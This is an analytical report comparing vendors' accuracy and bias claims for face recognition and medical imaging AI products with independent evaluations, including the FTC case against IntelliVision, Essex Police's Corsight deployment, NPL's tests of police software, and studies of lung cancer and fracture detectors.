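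NIST convincingly shows that demographic differences exist, but not how large they are on the street. It says that poor photographs may increase or reduce them, depending on the algorithm. Grother showed that very small, blurred faces can produce high similarity scores between different people. Tests on good portraits can therefore show that an algorithm treats groups unequally without predicting its false alarm rate on distant faces.

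### The IntelliVision case

IntelliVision Technologies of San Jose, California, sold face recognition software that let customers register a face and use it to gain access through products such as home alarm systems and touch panels. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company claimed on its website from late 2018 to early 2024 that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", and attributed this to training on "millions of faces". It told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, and said on its website that a photograph or video could not fool the system. Quartz found a company fact sheet that listed accuracy "as high as +99%".

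IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and on 19 December 2023 none ranked in the top 100 in NIST's table of false non-match rates. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, used these public results as evidence. It alleged that the company had no testing to support its claims about accuracy and bias, and no adequate testing for its claim about photographs and videos. It also alleged that the "millions of faces" came from about 100,000 people, whose images the company had altered to create many variants.

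The fact sheet's 99% could still have been true. The Bipartisan Policy Center found in 2023 that many one-to-one algorithms were 98% to 99% accurate for every demographic group, at a false match rate of 0.03%, so a product could reach 99% without ranking near the top of the market. But the NIST ranking contradicted the fact sheet's comparison with competitors, and the differences between groups contradicted its claim of zero bias.

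IntelliVision entered NIST's public test at least three times while making claims that the results did not support. Its case weakens the argument, made by defenders of developers' figures, that a company with inflated claims would have little reason to enter a public test. Buyers may not have looked up IntelliVision's ranking, and NIST does not check advertisements.

The FTC announced a proposed settlement with IntelliVision on 3 December 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims*, 2024) and finalised it in January 2025. The commissioners approved it unanimously after receiving no public comments. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

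The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans the company from misrepresenting its accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect fakes. It may make a claim on these subjects only if it already has competent and reliable testing to support it. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record:

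- the dates, methods and results of all tests;
- the source and number of the images, and how many different people they show;
- any technique used to alter the images;
- demographic information, if collected;
- anything that contradicts or qualifies the results.

Counting people separately from images would make the "millions of faces" claim harder to repeat. IntelliVision must also keep unfavourable tests and complaints for five years after it last makes the claim they concern. The order lasts at least 20 years. It imposes no fine for the earlier advertising, but a violation can lead to a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

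The company may rely on a third party's tests, but its own are enough if they meet the standard. The order therefore lets regulators inspect the evidence behind a claim but leaves the company in charge of producing it.

### Rankings in advertisements

IntelliVision's claims conflicted with its NIST results. More often, the problem is that a vendor chooses which true result to quote. Neurotechnology's page lists 16 NIST rankings, covering eight search scenarios with and without a threshold. In February 2023, four companies could each truthfully advertise a first place. Idemia led on the largest mugshot gallery and NEC on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. SenseTime led in two categories, one of them for webcam images, and CloudWalk led in four, including profile photographs and border checks.

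A vendor can also compare itself with only some of its competitors. Trueface announced in 2021 that its first entry in the search test had placed it in the top three among Western companies. Biometric Update's *Trueface among Western facial recognition accuracy leaders with high scores* reported its overall ranks as 16th of 189 entries for profile photographs and 15th of 133 for images from kiosks.

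ROC, an American developer formerly called Rank One Computing, also compares itself with Western companies. Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post ‘best in the West’ accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* covered its March 2025 announcement. ROC was first in matching mugshots with mugshots but second among Western providers on average error across all search tests. In September, ROC (2025) called itself the "#1 Western Vendor" for investigative search. This mode has no threshold, and its ranking does not reflect false positives.

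The word "Western" excludes strong competitors. CloudWalk and SenseTime, both Chinese, led in six of the eight categories in February 2023. The restriction may still be useful to an American agency that cannot buy Chinese software, but other buyers would want the full table.

Neurotechnology said that its algorithm gave the best results among those with the same template size. A template is the set of numbers that the software stores for each face. Smaller templates save memory, so this comparison could matter to a customer with limited storage. Innovatrics reported a place in the global top ten in July 2025 and highlighted webcam images and visa portraits, where its results stood out.

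Vendors can also choose which fairness results to announce. In 2022 Corsight announced equal false match rates for men and women in the Black and white test groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* also reported the company's scores on NIST's summary measure, which divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean for all groups. A score of 1 means that all groups have the same rate. Corsight scored 1.01 for misses and 20.63 for false matches. At least one group therefore had a false match rate about 20 times the geometric mean, even if the groups in the announcement did not differ.

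Some claims match NIST's results. In 2022 Idemia said that its one-to-one algorithm was the fairest of the 100 most accurate. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported that the algorithm ranked fourth for accuracy in three categories of photograph, seventh in another and ninth for mugshots taken 12 years apart. Idemia was right to count it among the most accurate. The company also identified the comparison group and the date of NIST's report, so a buyer could look up the fairness scores. Trueface's claim may have been equally true, but readers needed the full table to see that its algorithms ranked about 15th in the world.

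### What NIST does not test

Grother stresses that NIST's test results are neither a certification nor a purchasing recommendation. NIST's main tests also leave out the customer's camera, and nearly all errors in the Department of Homeland Security's 2022 tests of complete systems came from the camera. NIST also tests algorithms on stored video, but a police force or shop still has to choose where to put its cameras and how to light the scene.

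In an investigation, the safeguard against false positives is a person, who has to reject every wrong candidate on the list. Grother notes that software is far better than humans at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the humans are tired, untrained or short of time. Police can also overlook other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Porcha Woodruff was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match. She was eight months pregnant, and video showed that the suspect was not. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition errors.

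NIST also does not control the threshold that customers use. Customers often follow the supplier's recommendation, which may be based on internal trials with a different mix of people. If the false positive rate is higher for a group that the trials left out, and the customer searches for many people from that group, false alarms will be more common than the supplier predicted. NIST advises customers to consider external tests before deployment and to run large batches of searches on the installed system.

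A customer may not be running the version that NIST tested. Romine explained that developers send NIST prototypes, which are not necessarily available as finished products. Customers may also keep old software for years while the developer advertises its latest result. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Recent algorithms from Idemia and Paravision found a strong match, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Two algorithms from 2014, by Cogent and NEC, failed to match the photographs. NEC was among the leaders in NIST's 2024 results, but a customer still running its 2014 software would not have that accuracy.

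## Facial recognition in police use: laboratory and field results

A police force that buys face recognition software needs to know how well it will work with the force's own cameras, streets and watchlists. Published tests of two products that British police use help show this. Essex Police uses Corsight's Apollo 4 to scan passers-by from vans. Forces across the country use Cognitec's software to search the Police National Database for people photographed in past incidents.

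### Corsight's claims to Essex Police

Essex Police has used live facial recognition regularly since August 2024. Its contractor, Digital Barriers, provides a system that runs Corsight's algorithm. When the force asked for independent evidence on bias, Corsight cited two American tests from 2022. *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026) explains how Corsight arrived at the "bias differential" of 0.0006 that journalists could not find in NIST's public data.

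Corsight took its false match rates for four groups from NIST's one-to-one test, at a threshold that gave white men a rate of 0.0010. The rate was 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. The difference between the highest and lowest rates, 0.0006, was calculated from selected test results, but an earlier version of the police assessment stated that NIST itself had identified the algorithm as the least biased.

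Subtracting one group's rate from another's makes the difference look small. If a stricter threshold cut every rate to a tenth of its value, the "differential" would fall to 0.00006, but Black women would still have more than twice the false match rate of white women. The claim also rests on only four groups. Computer Weekly looked at NIST's comparison across more ages, sexes and ethnicities, in which Corsight's highest false match rate was 113 times its lowest. The ratio was 5 for Idemia's algorithm, the best on this measure.

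The threshold behind these figures would produce too many false alerts for police to use on a street. At a false match rate of 0.001, software that compared each face with 2,000 portraits, one at a time, would raise a false alert for about 86% of passers-by.

In the other American test, by the Department of Homeland Security, Corsight's software had a correct identification rate of 99.8% overall and more than 99.3% for every skin tone group, according to Ashby and colleagues. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch pointed out to Computer Weekly that the department had compared how often the software recognised people in each group, but not how often it confused them with someone else. IPVM, which covers and tests surveillance equipment, found that several other manufacturers did about as well as Corsight in the same test.

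Essex Police also took its threshold from tests of another product. In an early assessment, the force promised a threshold of at least 0.6 because NPL had found equal false positive rates at that setting, but NPL had tested NEC's software, which has a different scoring scale. The force later chose 55 on Corsight's scale of 1 to 100. Before that, in a two-day trial in July 2024 with its own officers as subjects, it had recorded no false positives at 45. A trial that short can reveal gross faults, but it cannot measure a false alert rate of one in tens of thousands.

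### How NPL tested the software

NPL reused video that police had recorded in July and August 2022, on four days in London and one in Cardiff. Each recruited subject walked past the cameras about ten times. Staff scanned a barcode on the subject's badge for every walk, so the laboratory knew how many chances the software had to recognise each person.

NPL then ran the video twice. In the first run, the watchlist included the subjects' own portraits, and the TPIR was the share of walks that produced the right match. In the second run, NPL removed those portraits, so any alert for a subject had to be false. It averaged each person's results before comparing groups.

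The video also showed about 132,000 members of the public. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) discarded the alerts they triggered because it could not tell who they were. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is therefore based only on about 4,000 walks by the test subjects, and a single subject who resembles someone on the watchlist can cause several false alerts.

### Why one test found 89% and another 51%

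The University of Cambridge criminologists Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey ran the Chelmsford trial with 188 actors in February 2025. Biometric Update reported that the system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist at threshold 55. The National Physical Laboratory had measured 89.3% at the same threshold.

Neither watchlist size nor the mix of subjects can explain this gap. NPL's watchlist had 180,000 portraits, about 90 times as many as Essex Police normally uses, and a longer list, if anything, makes the right person slightly harder to find. Even white men, the group recognised least often in NPL's test, had a TPIR of 86.5%. With 188 actors, chance could move the Cambridge result by several percentage points, but not by 39.

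Lighting is a more plausible cause. NPL's video came from bright summer days, and even then the TPIR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. In February the light is weaker and people are more likely to wear hats and scarves. The Cambridge researchers also studied how much objects covering the face affected differences between groups.

The cameras also differed. NPL's video came from other forces' equipment, while the actors in Chelmsford walked past the vans that Essex Police used, with their own lenses, mounting height and distance from the pavement. The Essex system processed faces live, whereas NPL processed its recordings afterwards. A different software version or face detection setting could also have contributed. In NPL's earlier test of NEC's software, looser detection rules alone raised the TPIR by four points.

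The way testers count can also change the result. NPL had two cameras covering the same stretch of street and combined both views of a walk into one result, so the software had two chances. If the Cambridge figure counted each camera view separately, and two views each had an independent 50.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 76% of walks. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a hat or a lowered head affects both views. Counting could therefore explain only part of the gap.

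A check that Essex Police made for another reason supports the lower figure. After a false alert in Southend on 19 October 2024, the force replayed that day's video at a lower threshold. Ashby and colleagues report that the live system, set at 55, produced five alerts, one of them false. The replay, set at 40, produced the same five and four more. Officers thought the four additional people looked like people on the watchlist but could not be certain.

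If the officers were right, the live system found four wanted people that day and missed at least four, so its TPIR was no higher than 50%. Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 seems to have doubled the number of people found in Southend, whereas it raised the TPIR only from 89% to 95% in NPL's video. Genuine matches apparently scored lower in Southend than in the video, which would happen if the cameras there captured poorer images of faces.

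This affects the choice of threshold. The Cambridge researchers concluded that the force could safely lower it. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, gave different advice based on NPL's results. According to Essex Police, he said that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would find 1.7% more people, which might not justify a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

Both of Taylor's numbers seem to come from NPL's test with 180,000 portraits. With a watchlist of 2,000, the increase in false alerts would be about one-ninetieth as large, or one more false alert per 39,000 passers-by. The increase in people found could be well above 1.7% if scores in Essex are generally lower. The case for lowering the threshold is therefore stronger than the advice suggests, though lowering it could also increase differences between groups.

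In December 2025 the Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, urged the force to bring the two research teams together to find out why their results differed. It also recommended regular local testing.

### The disagreement over bias

Both tests found that the software recognised Black men most often. In the Cambridge trial, its identification rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people, a statistically significant difference. In NPL's test, the true positive identification rate was 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men. NPL tested all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together, and the differences were not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.15). If the software treated all six groups alike, samples of this size would still show differences at least this large about 15% of the time.

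These findings are compatible, because statistical significance depends on the sample and the test as well as on the size of the difference. In NPL's comparison, more Black subjects attended on 28 July than on other days, and that day had the best recognition conditions, so part of their advantage may have come from the weather or the location. However, NPL did find a significant difference by ethnicity at threshold 40, with a TPIR of 97.4% for Black subjects and 94.2% for white subjects.

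A non-significant result means that the test could not rule out chance, not that the groups are equal. Corsight AI nevertheless announced that NPL's findings meant its system "maintains consistent identification performance and error rates regardless of who is being observed".

Bland told Liberty Investigates that, with the camera setup used in Essex, a Black offender was more likely to be identified than others. The force reviewed its past deployments and found no racial disparity in what happened after an alert. But this kind of check cannot detect the bias found in the Cambridge trial, because the figures leave out people the software misses.

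There is less evidence on false alerts, and it is more worrying. Ashby and colleagues summarise the Cambridge findings as showing no disparity in incorrect identifications. But Liberty Investigates reported that four of the six people misidentified in the trial were Black, while Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each misidentification had a one in four chance of involving a Black person, at least four of the six would involve Black people about 4% of the time.

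The National Physical Laboratory called the software equitable at a threshold of 55, where only three subjects had false alerts, too few to reveal a difference between demographic groups. At a threshold of 50, it found a significant difference. The false positive identification rate at that threshold, using the full list of 180,000, was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white subjects.

### The pause and the 2026 restart

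Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The force told Computer Weekly that it had paused because the Cambridge study indicated a potential bias (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*). Ashby and colleagues also link the decision to three false alerts in the preceding nine days.

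The force says on its website that poor-quality watchlist images caused all its false alerts. The assessment supports this for the Southend alert, which came from a thumbnail, and for the 18 August alert, which came from an image file of only 1.9 kilobytes. For the 23 August alert, the score was 55.19, barely over the threshold, and the two people looked very similar.

The last alert is harder to blame on poor image quality. The watchlist image, which showed a missing child in profile, was a 216-kilobyte file, more than twice the recommended size. The software gave the wrong person a score of 75.46, whereas no false match in NPL's test scored above 61. A threshold of 63 would not have prevented this alert, though a buyer might have concluded from NPL's test that it would prevent all false alerts.

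Corsight and the force then changed the settings. The system now rejects watchlist portraits with faces less than 100 pixels wide, and it waits until a passing face reaches a resolution of 60 pixels, up from 50, before searching for a match. These changes should reduce false alerts from poor images. The second may also increase misses, because some people never come close enough to the camera. Corsight also said it had reduced the difference in recognition rates between groups.

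Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments in April 2026. Corsight AI's figures for the first 22 of these deployments, reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, show about 353,000 faces scanned, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false matches.

Scanning 353,000 faces without a false alert is a good record, but it does not show that the update worked. Before the pause, Ashby and colleagues counted four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces, or one in about 650,000. At that rate, the old system would have had a better than even chance of matching the record. Officers also did not intervene after 30 of the 173 alerts, so nobody confirmed those people's identities face to face.

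The record also doesn't include the number of people the system missed. If all 173 alerts were correct and the TPIR was 89%, about 194 people on the watchlist walked past and the system missed 21 of them. If the TPIR was 50.7%, about 341 walked past and it missed 168. In either case, the force would have seen the same 173 alerts and made the same arrests. The Data Ethics Committee (2025) recorded in November that nobody can determine whom the algorithm missed. Only another trial with people whose presence is known could show whether the update improved recognition.

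### How false alerts grow with the watchlist

Suppose that software compares a passer-by with each portrait separately, and that each comparison has a small probability *f* of a false match. With *N* portraits, the chance of at least one false match is:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *f*, when the result is small

NPL measured a false positive identification rate of 0.17% with a list of 180,000 portraits, which corresponds to about one false match per 100 million comparisons. The laboratory tested only this large list because a short one would have produced too few false alerts to study. When it scaled the results down to smaller lists, it assumed that the true positive identification rate stayed the same.

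List size can decide whether a system is acceptable. At threshold 50, Black women had the highest FPIR of any group:

| Portraits on the watchlist | FPIR for Black women | Within the police guideline of 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 (measured) | 2.67% | No |
| 18,000 (estimated) | 0.267% | No |
| 1,800 (estimated) | 0.027% | Yes |

On this basis, NPL considered the software equitable at a threshold of 50 with the shortest list, but not with a list of 18,000 portraits. The measured rate had a standard error of 1.73 percentage points, so the estimates for shorter lists are also very uncertain.

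The rate of false matches also depends on who is on the watchlist. NPL's had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. A real watchlist of 2,000 portraits, mostly of white men, would contain few people the software might mistake a Black woman for. Essex Police does not normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so outsiders cannot adjust NPL's estimates to match them.

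At NPL's overall rate, a list of 2,000 would produce about 49 false alerts among the 2.6 million faces scanned before the pause, but the force recorded four. Essex crowds and watchlists differ from NPL's, the force's count of faces may include the same person more than once, and seven false alerts in a test are a weak basis for a forecast. Some false alerts may also have gone unrecorded because officers did not stop the person. The false-alert result looks better in the field than in the laboratory, whereas the TPIR looked much worse.

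Police can mix up these rates in public explanations. On its website, Essex Police put the chance of a false alert below 0.2% and equated this with a rate under one in 57,000, but 0.2% is one in 500. The percentage appears to come from NPL's figure for a list of 180,000 and the ratio from its estimate for a list of 1,800. On the same page, the force reported scanning more than 108,000 faces in 76 deployments, although it had counted over 2.5 million in its own assessment.

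### Cognitec and the Police National Database

A retrospective search compares a still photograph of an unknown person with stored portraits, mainly from police custody. A false positive may make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, the version then used by the national database. The laboratory searched about 180,000 portraits using 3,513 photographs of people whose portraits were in the set. With no match-score threshold, the correct portrait came first in 3,510 searches, a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 99.91%. It came second in two searches, and the software could not process the photograph in the remaining one.

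Like NIST's results for investigative searches, this figure gives no information about false positives. To measure those, NPL applied thresholds and made another 3,914 searches for people whose portraits it had left out:

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, all subjects | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
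| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The 0.04% rate for white subjects is based on very few false positives, so an exact ratio calculated from it would be unreliable. The difference between white subjects and the others was still far too large to attribute to chance.

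A threshold of 0.90 removed all false positives but led to different miss rates across groups. The true positive identification rate fell to 87% for Black subjects, compared with 91% for white and 98% for Asian subjects. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a better compromise, at least for these photographs and a database of this size. The national database, however, contains millions of portraits. If a list were 100 times as long as NPL's, a false positive identification rate of 0.2% would rise to about 18%.

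NPL also estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if police searched for people in proportion to recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of these candidates, although they account for 69% of the arrests in NPL's data. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and Black women 9%, compared with 1%. The laboratory noted that the mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

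The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias. The share of searches producing possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the chiefs reversed the change.

The forces' complaint does not show how many useful leads they lost, because a "possible match" may be the right person or a stranger, and a higher threshold removes matches of both kinds. On NPL's photographs, moving from 0.70 to 0.90 would have removed about 8 in every 100 correct matches and every false one. Those photographs were sharp and mostly taken from the front, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Security camera pictures are often much worse, so the real loss of correct matches was probably greater. To measure that loss, the police would have needed to check how many of the matches that disappeared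 were correct, which the total number of possible matches does not show.

### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, has chosen an Idemia algorithm for its new face-matching service. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm made no mistakes on the photographs used to test Cognitec's. The lowest score for a correct match was 3981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3051, so any threshold between them gave a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100% and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of zero.

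A perfect score shows no differences between groups, so NPL also tested thresholds that were too low. At a threshold with an overall FPIR of 2.0%, the rate was 2.4% for Black subjects and 1.5% for white subjects. At a similar overall rate, Cognitec's software had rates of 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. The new algorithm is therefore much more consistent between these groups, as well as more accurate. At very high thresholds, it still missed Black women more often than Black men.

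Despite this result, searches of the national database may still produce errors. The test used good photographs of 401 people and a set of portraits far smaller than the national database. As the threshold rose from 1860 to 2343, the FPIR fell from 10% to 1%. If it kept falling at the same pace, it would be about 0.004% at a threshold of 3500, or 0.4% with a database 100 times as large. Even 0.4% would be very good, but poor photographs lower the scores of correct matches, and NPL warned that users may need to adjust the threshold for them. If investigators lower it to recover lost leads, as they did with Cognitec's software, false positives will return.

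### Documented wrongful arrests

In Britain, Liberty Investigates reported that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited. Retrospective search software had wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage.

The number of known misidentifications in the United States has risen quickly. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counted at least seven confirmed cases, according to *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025). Six of the people wrongly accused were Black. Another count had reached nine by March 2026. A later publication listed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) puts the number of wrongful arrests at more than a dozen.

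These counts are minimums, because a case becomes known only when the arrested person can show that the police were wrong and someone publicises it. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and arrests that police made with the technology. A rising count may reflect more use, more errors or more attention from lawyers and journalists.

The cases show how a false match can survive a human check. A search of a large database tends to return whichever innocent person looks most like the suspect. If detectives then put that person's photograph in a lineup, a witness may choose it because of the same resemblance, and the police may mistake that choice for independent confirmation.

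## Medical imaging products against external validation

Hospitals buying image analysis software have no equivalent of NIST's tables, which list most face recognition vendors in one place. European law requires makers to supply clinical evidence before a product can carry the CE mark, which permits its sale in the European Union, but the public cannot see that evidence. In the United States, the FDA publishes a summary for each product it clears, often with results from the maker's own tests. For other evidence, buyers depend mainly on journal articles.

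### How much independent evidence exists

*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) covers 173 CE-marked products from 90 vendors. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper. Three years earlier, a survey with the same main title (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) had found papers for only 36 of 100 products. Time on the market explains part of the increase. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with papers rose from 39% to 81%.

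Most products still have little published evidence. About 39% of the 173 products had one to three papers, and 34% had none. The surveys counted papers regardless of their results, so having a paper doesn't mean a product did well.

Antonissen and colleagues checked each paper's authors, funding and disclosures to decide whether it was independent of the vendor. In the first survey 49% of the papers were independent, compared with 45% of the newer papers, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.29). The newer group included 188 independent papers, so the body of independent evidence grew considerably, but vendors were still involved in more than half of the new research.

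Most of this research measures how accurate the software is on its own. Only about 24% of the newer papers examined its effect on doctors' diagnoses, treatment, patients' health or costs. About 16% were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the study before collecting the images, and 11% used data from more than one country.

### Seven lung cancer products on the same X-rays

In May 2026 Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals and colleagues published a test of seven products that look for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, the products were Annalise Enterprise CXR, Gleamer's ChestView, InferVision's InferRead DR Chest, Milvue's TechCare Chest, Oxipit's ChestEye, Qure.ai's qXR and Rayscape CXR. Hall (2026) noted in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*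 that all seven had the CE mark but only qXR had FDA clearance.

*Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* used consecutive X-rays of 5,235 adults whom family doctors and other primary care staff had referred to Sheffield hospitals, for any reason, between July 2020 and February 2021. To set the reference standard, the researchers looked up which patients the hospitals' lung specialists had diagnosed with cancer by August 2021, then checked whether the tumour was visible on the X-ray in hindsight. It was visible in 72 patients, or 1.4%, which is typical of such referrals in Britain.

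| Measure | Seven products | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% to 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% to 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% to 28.4% | about 37% (calculated from the rows above) |
| Accuracy | 58.7% to 97.5% | 98.1% |

The least sensitive product found 15 of the 72 cancers and the most sensitive found 56, while the radiologists found 43. Three products found more than the radiologists and four found fewer. Plain accuracy is again misleading, because software that called every X-ray clear would have been 98.6% accurate, higher than all seven products and the radiologists.

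Some of the spread arises because makers choose different thresholds. Thresholds cannot explain all of it, because the AUC, which covers every threshold, also ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 among the six products that gave a continuous score. Products with more false alarms also did not always miss fewer cancers. The product with a specificity of 58.9% almost certainly also had the lowest accuracy, 58.7%, since patients without a visible cancer made up nearly 99% of the sample. If so, it found only about 32 of the 72 cancers, fewer than the radiologists did.

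The products also flagged different patients. The kappa for their agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A hospital that replaced one product with another would therefore get alerts for different patients, as well as a different number of alerts.

Every product raised more false alarms than the radiologists, with the excess ranging from 10 to 2,039. The researchers calculated that if each extra false alarm led to a CT scan, at roughly £120 a scan, the cost for these patients would be between £1,200 and £244,000. They also warned that having a radiologist check the alerts may not prevent these scans, because people hesitate to overrule software when they could be blamed for a missed cancer.

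The seven products describe their findings in different terms, so the researchers had to decide which outputs counted as detecting a tumour. In one example, a product outlined the abnormal area correctly but labelled it a partly collapsed lung, and in another the label was infection. A tester who scored only the outline would count these as successes, but a doctor who relied on the label might not suspect cancer.

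The reference standard also affected the results. When the team tested the products against tumours that radiologists had reported, instead of visible tumours that doctors later confirmed, the AUCs ranged only from 0.81 to 0.88. Differences between products were statistically significant in four of 15 pairs, compared with nine against the confirmed tumours. A product that did badly on confirmed tumours could look fairly average against radiologists' reports.

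With only 72 cancers, each sensitivity estimate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain a range of 57 points. However, the images all came from one hospital trust and one X-ray system, so the products might rank differently elsewhere.

RT Medical reported that the researchers anonymised the products, so outsiders cannot see how each product ranked. They cannot compare the 20.8% with what its maker advertises, and a hospital using one of the seven cannot tell whether it has the best or the worst. The test is strong evidence that products sold for the same purpose differ greatly, but it cannot show whether any vendor exaggerated.

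An earlier British study, *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (Maiter and colleagues, 2023), did name its product. It tested one program on 5,722 chest X-rays from patients referred by primary care. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening* identifies the program as version 1.0 of Samsung's ALND. Against confirmed cancer diagnoses, the program's sensitivity was 60.9% and its specificity 83.3%, and about one alert in 18 was correct. Normal anatomy caused about 70% of the 943 false alarms.

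The radiologists' reports in that test had a sensitivity of 80%, about 20 points higher than in the 2026 test, although the patients were similar. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because few patients had cancer. A vendor's claim that its product "outperforms radiologists" therefore depends heavily on which radiologists and patients the vendor used for comparison.

### Three fracture detectors in Munich

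Fracture detection allows a closer check of makers' figures because researchers have published test results for named products. *Evaluation of commercial AI algorithms for the detection of fractures* (Luiken, Lemke and colleagues, 2025) tested Gleamer's BoneView, AZmed's Rayvolve and Radiobotics' RBfracture on X-rays of 1,037 adults. The Technical University of Munich took the images between January and March 2025. Radiologists' reports served as the reference standard, with CT scans used to confirm or rule out fractures where available. About 307 patients had a fracture.

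The FDA files for BoneView and Rayvolve contain their makers' figures. The FDA (2023) published BoneView's results at two thresholds. The software draws a solid box around a definite fracture and a dotted box around a suspicious area, so its sensitivity depends on whether dotted boxes count as detections. Innolitics hosts a copy of the 2022 file containing AZmed's figures for Rayvolve. For RBfracture, AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* summarises the closest comparison, a study at hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands.

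| Product | Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Gleamer, solid boxes only | 84.1% | 93.2% | 88.7% |
| BoneView | Gleamer, solid and dotted boxes | 92.8% | 81.1% | 87.0% |
| BoneView | Munich | 75.6% | 92.3% | 84.0% |
| Rayvolve | AZmed, 2022 | 98.8% | 88.6% | 93.7% |
| Rayvolve | Munich | 79.5% | 90.3% | 84.9% |
| RBfracture | Three hospitals | 80% to 86% | 93% to 96% | 87% to 91% |
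| RBfracture | Munich | 60.9% | 93.6% | 77.2% |

The last column makes the tests easier to compare because it partly cancels out differences in threshold. It also explains the Munich team's AUCs of 84.0%, 84.9% and 77.2%, which are exactly the averages of sensitivity and specificity. An AUC equals this average when testers reduce a product's answers to yes or no and draw the curve through a single threshold. AZmed's AUC of 0.986 comes from a full range of scores, so comparing it with Munich's 0.849 would exaggerate the gap. Comparing the averages, 93.7% and 84.9%, is fairer.

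The size of BoneView's gap depends on how the Munich team treated doubtful findings. Morton's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* reports that the team recorded each answer as "none", "suspicion" or "yes". If only "yes" counted as an alert, the row for solid boxes is the matching one, and sensitivity fell by about nine points while specificity stayed almost the same. If "suspicion" also counted, sensitivity fell by 17 points but specificity rose by 11. In both cases, the average of sensitivity and specificity fell by only three to five points.

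Fractures were also less common among the Munich patients, 30% of whom had one. In Gleamer's adult test set, 3,886 of 8,918 radiographs (44%) were positive, according to Innolitics. Using the figures for solid boxes, about 91% of alerts would be correct in Gleamer's set and 81% in Munich. Most of that drop comes from the lower fracture rate, since only 84% of BoneView's alerts in Munich would have been correct even at its advertised sensitivity and specificity.

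AZmed's file gives a miss rate of 1.2% for Rayvolve, but in Munich the product missed 20.5%, or about 63 of 307 patients. The threshold cannot explain much of the gap, because specificity was nearly the same in both tests. AZmed scored 2,626 individual radiographs from 851 patients, while the Munich study reported fractures per patient. A patient usually has several X-rays, so if the product needs to spot the fracture on only one of them, counting by patient should lower the miss rate.

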